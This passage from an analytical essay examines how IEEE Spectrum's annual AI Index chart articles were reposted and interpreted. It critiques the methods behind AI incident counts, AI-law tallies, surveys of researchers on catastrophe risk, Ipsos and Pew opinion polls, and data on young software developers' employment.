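The articles could have reached many engineers, since IEEE has more than 400,000 members and the magazine comes with membership. But that figure doesn't show how many people opened a particular article. Spectrum also publishes lists of its top AI stories each December, which are closer to a measure of interest, though a click doesn't show that an article changed a reader's mind about AI.

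Other organisations shared the articles. Stanford listed the 2021 and 2024 articles on its news pages, but got the year wrong in the second title, giving it as IEEE Spectrum's *15 Graphs That Explain the State of AI in 2025* (2024). The computer engineering department of Binus University in Indonesia reposted *15 Graphs You Need to See to Understand AI in 2021*, which is the clearest case of the charts reaching future engineers. The blog post *Summarized AI Information by IEEE* (2024) includes several years of the articles in a reading list.

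Summaries of the charts covered money more often than any other subject. NAB Amplify, which writes for broadcasters, repeated the 2022 charts on investment and training cost. The data blog of the Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore copied Strickland's 2024 text on investment in generative AI. OODA Loop's brief for security professionals listed costs and investment from the 2025 article. The daily.dev summary for software developers, *Stanford's AI Index for 2026 Shows the State of AI*, included the record investment total and the 50 American models.

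The comparison of closed and open models spread further than any other benchmark chart. Il Sole 24 Ore reproduced it, and the law firm Foley & Lardner repeated its finding in a note, but the finding was soon out of date. The 2025 edition reported that the best closed model's lead on the Arena fell from 8.04 percent in January 2024 to 1.70 percent in February 2025. A client who chose a closed model in 2024 because of the note would have had good reason to reconsider within a year. The lead later widened again.

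Other sites repeated Spectrum's evidence of AI's limits less often. NAB Amplify did mention the limits of computer vision in 2022. But OODA Loop's list of topics from the 2025 article leaves out the doctors' trial, and daily.dev's list of key findings includes the jump on Humanity's Last Exam from 8.8 percent to over 50 percent but not the clock-reading result. Two summaries are a small sample, though the omissions are unsurprising, since a record score makes a better headline than a null result. Old charts also kept circulating. The Lifeboat Foundation posted the opening of the 2022 article in January 2023, after ChatGPT's release had changed much of what the article described.

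Readers' own accounts are much rarer than reposts. One blogger, zelle (2025), wrote that the biggest surprise in the 2025 article was a survey in which most people didn't expect AI to replace them at work. This suggests that a chart can correct a reader's expectations, but zelle is only one reader and may not be an engineer. No survey appears to compare the beliefs of engineers who read the articles with those of engineers who didn't, so the claim that Spectrum shaped the profession's view of AI remains a guess.

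Such a survey would also have to separate Spectrum's effect from that of others using the same data. Scientific American reported the same counts of 40, 15 and three notable models in 2025, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025* (2025) offered ten charts of its own. An engineer who thought in spring 2025 that China was catching up could have got that idea from any of these sources or from using DeepSeek.

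## Charts of incidents, laws and public opinion

Perry's 2023 article in IEEE Spectrum included a chart of AI incidents, which are reported cases of harm or misuse. She wrote that their number was "shooting up". The data came from AIAAIC, a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation.

Her examples show how broad the count was. One was a fake video of Ukraine's president surrendering, an attempt to deceive a country at war. Another was the news that Intel had developed a system to monitor students' emotions over Zoom, which raised concerns about privacy and discrimination. Each counted as one incident, although the Intel story could enter the database before the system had harmed anyone.

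### From news reports to a yearly count

In 2024 the AI Index switched to the AI Incident Database (AIID), which launched in 2020. Someone submits a public report, usually a news story, about an event in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. A human editor checks whether AI played a large enough part for inclusion. If it did, the editor creates a new incident record or adds the report to an existing one, so ten articles about the same crash count as one incident. The AI Index plots the number of incidents in each year.

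| Edition | Database | Latest full year | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AIAAIC | 2021 | 260 |
| 2024 | AIID | 2023 | 123 |
| 2025 | AIID | 2024 | 233 |
| 2026 | AIID | 2025 | 362 |

Incidents appear to halve between the first two rows only because the rows use different databases. Stanford HAI reports that the AIID's yearly count stayed below 100 until 2022, so AIAAIC's count for 2021 was more than two and a half times as high.

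The AIID also keeps adding older cases. *AI Incident and Benchmark Trends*, a blog post by the security company RockCyber, repeats the 2025 edition's finding that incidents rose 56.4 percent in 2024. That implies 149 incidents in 2023, but the previous edition listed 123. The 56.4 percent increase therefore compares a revised count for 2023 with a first count for 2024. Using each year's first published count, incidents rose 89 percent in 2024 and 55 percent in 2025, so growth probably slowed.

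More press coverage can raise the count even if AI does no more harm. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the AIID relies on public media reports and so probably misses many incidents. Journalists have written far more about AI since ChatGPT's release, and a faulty chatbot that nobody would have reported in 2018 can now make the news. Editors also had to reconstruct incidents from before 2020 using old stories, so the counts for those years are probably too low. The database's coverage favours English-language media and well-known cases.

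The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news in many languages. It found 435 in January 2026, more than the AIID recorded in all of 2025. Both sources show a steep rise, which is some evidence that the AIID's trend isn't due only to its editors. But both depend on the news, so they can't separate a rise in harm from a rise in reporting.

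Wider use of AI would also produce more incidents even if each use were as safe as before. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*, 88 percent of organisations had adopted AI by the 2026 edition, and generative AI had reached 53 percent of the population within three years. A safety engineer would want the number of incidents per million uses, as airlines count accidents per million flights, but nobody has reliably counted the uses.

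The count also doesn't weight incidents by severity. Stanford's examples from 2025 include antisemitic posts by xAI's chatbot Grok and a wave of scams using fake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong. One woman nearly divorced her husband because of a scammer posing as Jin Dong. A single incident can have one victim or thousands, and Our World in Data notes that discussions in 2024 produced no agreed standard for a "serious" incident.

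Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 Spectrum article has an incident chart, although both years' editions of the AI Index reported large increases in incidents. Leaving it out is defensible, since the count is a poor measure of harm. But RockCyber reasonably argues that security teams should follow incidents as well as benchmarks, because they learn little from benchmark scores about what goes wrong after a model is deployed.

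### Risk as companies and researchers see it

Strickland's 2021 article covered risk through a McKinsey survey that asked companies which AI risks they considered relevant. Cybersecurity was the only risk that more than 50 percent of them chose. The low figures for other risks are weak evidence of complacency, because a company that uses AI to predict when its pumps will fail may have little reason to worry about fairness. The survey is better evidence of complacency where companies recognised a risk but did nothing about it. Strickland called that gap "disconcerting" in the part of her 2022 article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted.

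A newer survey by McKinsey and the AI Index suggests that companies have since done more. The share of companies with no responsible AI policies fell from 24 percent in 2024 to 11 percent in 2025. Stanford HAI reports that 59 percent named knowledge gaps as an obstacle and 48 percent named budgets. The survey relies on business leaders' accounts of their own companies and has no responses from China.

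In both years, 8 percent of the companies reported an AI incident, while the AIID's count rose by more than half. The two results are compatible because, among companies with any incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30 to 50 percent, and because the database would include scams by outsiders that most companies' answers would not. The share rating their response to incidents as "excellent" fell from 28 to 18 percent, which could mean that companies got worse at handling incidents or became more honest about how they handled them.

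Perry ended the 2023 article with a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language. She reported that 36 percent thought AI could cause a nuclear-level catastrophe and 73 percent expected it to soon lead to revolutionary social change. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), by Julian Michael and colleagues, bases its main results on 327 people who had published at least two papers in the field's leading venues in the previous three years. Only about 5 percent of eligible researchers volunteered, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

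Respondents marked whether they agreed with the statement that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a disaster this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Perry's "could" fairly reflects this. But someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred might well call it plausible, so the result doesn't mean that a third of researchers expected a catastrophe. The statement also covered only decisions made by AI, not much of what people might do with it.

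Perry's summary of the other results is less accurate. The 73 percent agreed that automation could plausibly bring changes this century on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Perry's "expect" is much stronger than "could plausibly", and her "soon" poorly describes a period that runs to 2100, though the word probably came from the survey's own short label for the question. She also wrote that nearly 90 percent thought AI's net impact was good, but that question was about NLP research.

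Perrault told Perry that the respondents were "mostly people who know what they are talking about", and that it would be interesting to ask them again. Repeating the survey would have been worthwhile, because Michael and colleagues ran it before ChatGPT came out. The result is better evidence of how common worry about catastrophe was within the field than of how likely a catastrophe is, because building language models is a different skill from forecasting a century of social change.

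### Counting laws

Under the heading "The law is starting to catch up", Perry charted AI-related laws in the 127 countries whose records Stanford searched. These countries passed one such law in 2016 and 37 in 2022, so most of them can't have passed one in 2022. Perry's wording could suggest that all 127 had passed laws.

The number of countries covered also changed between editions. Stanford HAI's *2022 AI Index Report* (2022) covered 25 countries, which passed 18 AI-related laws in 2021. Comparing that 18 with the next edition's 37 would therefore confuse an increase in lawmaking with the addition of countries. The rise from one to 37 doesn't have this problem, because Stanford used the same 127 countries for every year.

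Stanford counts a law if its text mentions AI. One of Perry's examples was a Spanish act that requires public bodies to consider ways of reducing bias in the algorithms they use. Another was a change to Latvia's national security law that allows restrictions on organisations important to security, including a company that develops AI. The two laws count equally, although the Latvian one, unlike the Spanish one, contains nothing about how to build a system that would be useful to most engineers.

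The method also misses important laws. The text of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, never mentions artificial intelligence, so a keyword search would not find it. Yet companies in the McKinsey survey named it more often than any other rule as an influence on their responsible AI work, with 60 percent citing it in 2025. Regulations issued by government agencies are counted separately. Stanford HAI (2024) found 25 AI-related regulations in the United States in 2023, up from one in 2016.

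A count of laws can show that legislators are paying more attention to AI, but it can't support the claim in Perry's heading that the law is catching up, because that also depends on what the laws require, whether anyone enforces them and how fast AI is changing. The 2024 article partly addressed this by separating laws that restrict AI from those that promote it, according to Foley & Lardner.

Strickland's 2025 article reported that U.S. states passed 131 AI-related laws in 2024. Stanford HAI gives 49 for 2023 and one for 2016, and reports that the number of federal laws remained low. Fifty-six of the 131 dealt with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of people. If 20 states pass nearly the same ban, the count rises by 20, while a federal ban covering all 50 states would add one. The chart is therefore a better guide to where legislators were active than to how strictly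 the country regulated AI.

The deepfake figure is probably the most useful one in the chart because it shows what the laws were about. An engineer working on image generators had good reason to look up each state's rules, while one using AI to inspect circuit boards could probably ignore a large share of them.

State law still matters to AI developers in late 2026. California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state.

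### What the Ipsos surveys measure

Several of the Spectrum articles used Ipsos's surveys. In 2023, Perry reported that 78 percent of people surveyed in China thought the benefits of AI products outweighed the drawbacks, compared with 35 percent in the United States and 31 percent in France. Her article opened with ChatGPT, but Ipsos had asked the questions before ChatGPT was released.

Opinion has since become more favourable in all three countries. The American share reached 42 percent in 2025, with 41 percent disagreeing, according to Ipsos (2025). The French share rose to 41 percent, and Stanford HAI reports a nine-point increase for China. The gap between China and the West in Perry's chart therefore stayed about the same size.

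Smith's 2026 article reported that 59 percent of respondents worldwide in the 2025 survey saw a net benefit in AI and 52 percent said it made them nervous. Nervousness had jumped from 39 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, then dipped to 50 percent before returning to 52. Stanford presented the figures as evidence that both optimism and anxiety were rising, but nearly all the increase in nervousness came around the time of ChatGPT's release, and Ipsos describes it as mostly flat since the previous year.

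Ipsos's own report also puts the share seeing a net benefit at 56 percent, three points below Stanford's figure for the same survey. Stanford's extra data from China can explain at most part of the difference. Even if every Chinese respondent had seen a net benefit, adding China to Ipsos's 30 countries would have raised the average only to 57 percent.

The 56 percent is an unweighted average of the 30 national results, so Switzerland counts as much as India. It describes the average country in the survey rather than the average person in the world, and it changes when Ipsos adds or drops a country.

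Ipsos interviewed 23,216 adults under 75, all online. In countries where many people have little internet access, such a sample probably includes too many young, urban and educated people, who may also be the keenest on AI. Stanford gives this warning about another online survey, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, in which Nigerian respondents were more urban and educated than the population. It should also apply to Ipsos's very positive results from Indonesia (85 percent) and Thailand (78 percent).

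Year-to-year changes can also mislead. Stanford highlights India's 14-point rise in nervousness in 2025 as the sharpest of any country. In Ipsos's data, the Indian figure had fallen from 58 to 51 percent the year before, then rose to 65. Swings that large could reflect real changes in opinion, but a change in who answered the survey is at least as plausible.

Pew Research Center (2025) uses a more reliable method in the United States. It recruits a panel by randomly sampling home addresses, which gives nearly every adult a chance of being chosen, and interviews people online or by telephone. Pew then weights the answers to match the population by age, education, race and other characteristics.

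One of Smith's figures depends heavily on the choice of survey. He reported that only 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI, the lowest share in any country Ipsos surveyed. Stanford HAI cited a Pew survey from the same spring in which 44 percent trusted the government and 47 percent distrusted it. Ipsos asked about regulating AI "responsibly" and Pew about regulating it "effectively", which may explain part of the gap. Americans were clearly sceptical, but the exact level of trust is uncertain.

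In a 2025 survey across the 50 states, 41 percent of Americans expected federal regulation of AI not to go far enough, 27 percent expected it to go too far, and the rest were unsure. Low trust therefore doesn't mean that Americans want the government to leave AI alone, though Smith's figure alone could easily give readers that impression.

### Jobs

Strickland's 2025 article reported that 60 percent of Ipsos's respondents expected AI to change their job within five years and 36 percent expected it to replace them. Both figures combine the answers "very likely" and "somewhat likely". Only 11 percent thought it very likely that AI would replace them, and 56 percent thought it unlikely. A year later, despite rapid progress in AI, the totals were almost the same, at 61 and 37 percent.

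People were more worried about the job market than about their own work. Ipsos found that 38 percent expected AI to improve their job and 16 percent expected AI to make it worse. For their country's job market, 31 percent expected AI to make it better and 35 percent expected AI to make it worse. Perhaps people know which parts of their own work are hard to automate and assume that other jobs are simpler.

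Pew's surveys found more pessimism in the United States. Sixty-four percent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, compared with 39 percent of AI experts. Software engineering was one of the few occupations on which the two groups agreed: about half of each expected fewer jobs.

The experts expected AI to spread through work faster than the public did, but Stanford's summary greatly exaggerates the gap. In the summary, the experts forecast that AI will assist 80 percent of American work hours in 2030, and the public forecasts 10 percent. Later in the chapter, the experts' figure is 18 percent, which matches the stated difference of 8.2 points between the groups, so 80 is almost certainly a mistake.

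Smith's article also charted the employment of young software developers, a useful check on the surveys because it measures jobs instead of expectations. Erik Brynjolfsson, a member of the AI Index's steering committee, and two colleagues studied American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell nearly 20 percent between its peak in late 2022 and July 2025, while older developers fared much better.

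AI is not the only possible cause. Interest rates rose in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared younger and older workers within the same companies and still found a decline in the occupations most exposed to AI. Company-wide cuts are therefore unlikely to explain the whole decline, though companies short of money may cut junior posts first.

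The payroll data and the Ipsos answers can both be right. A large fall in employment among young American developers would barely change an average across all workers in 30 countries. Ipsos also asked people about their current job, which leaves out graduates who can't find a first programming job. They would be the people most affected if companies respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners.
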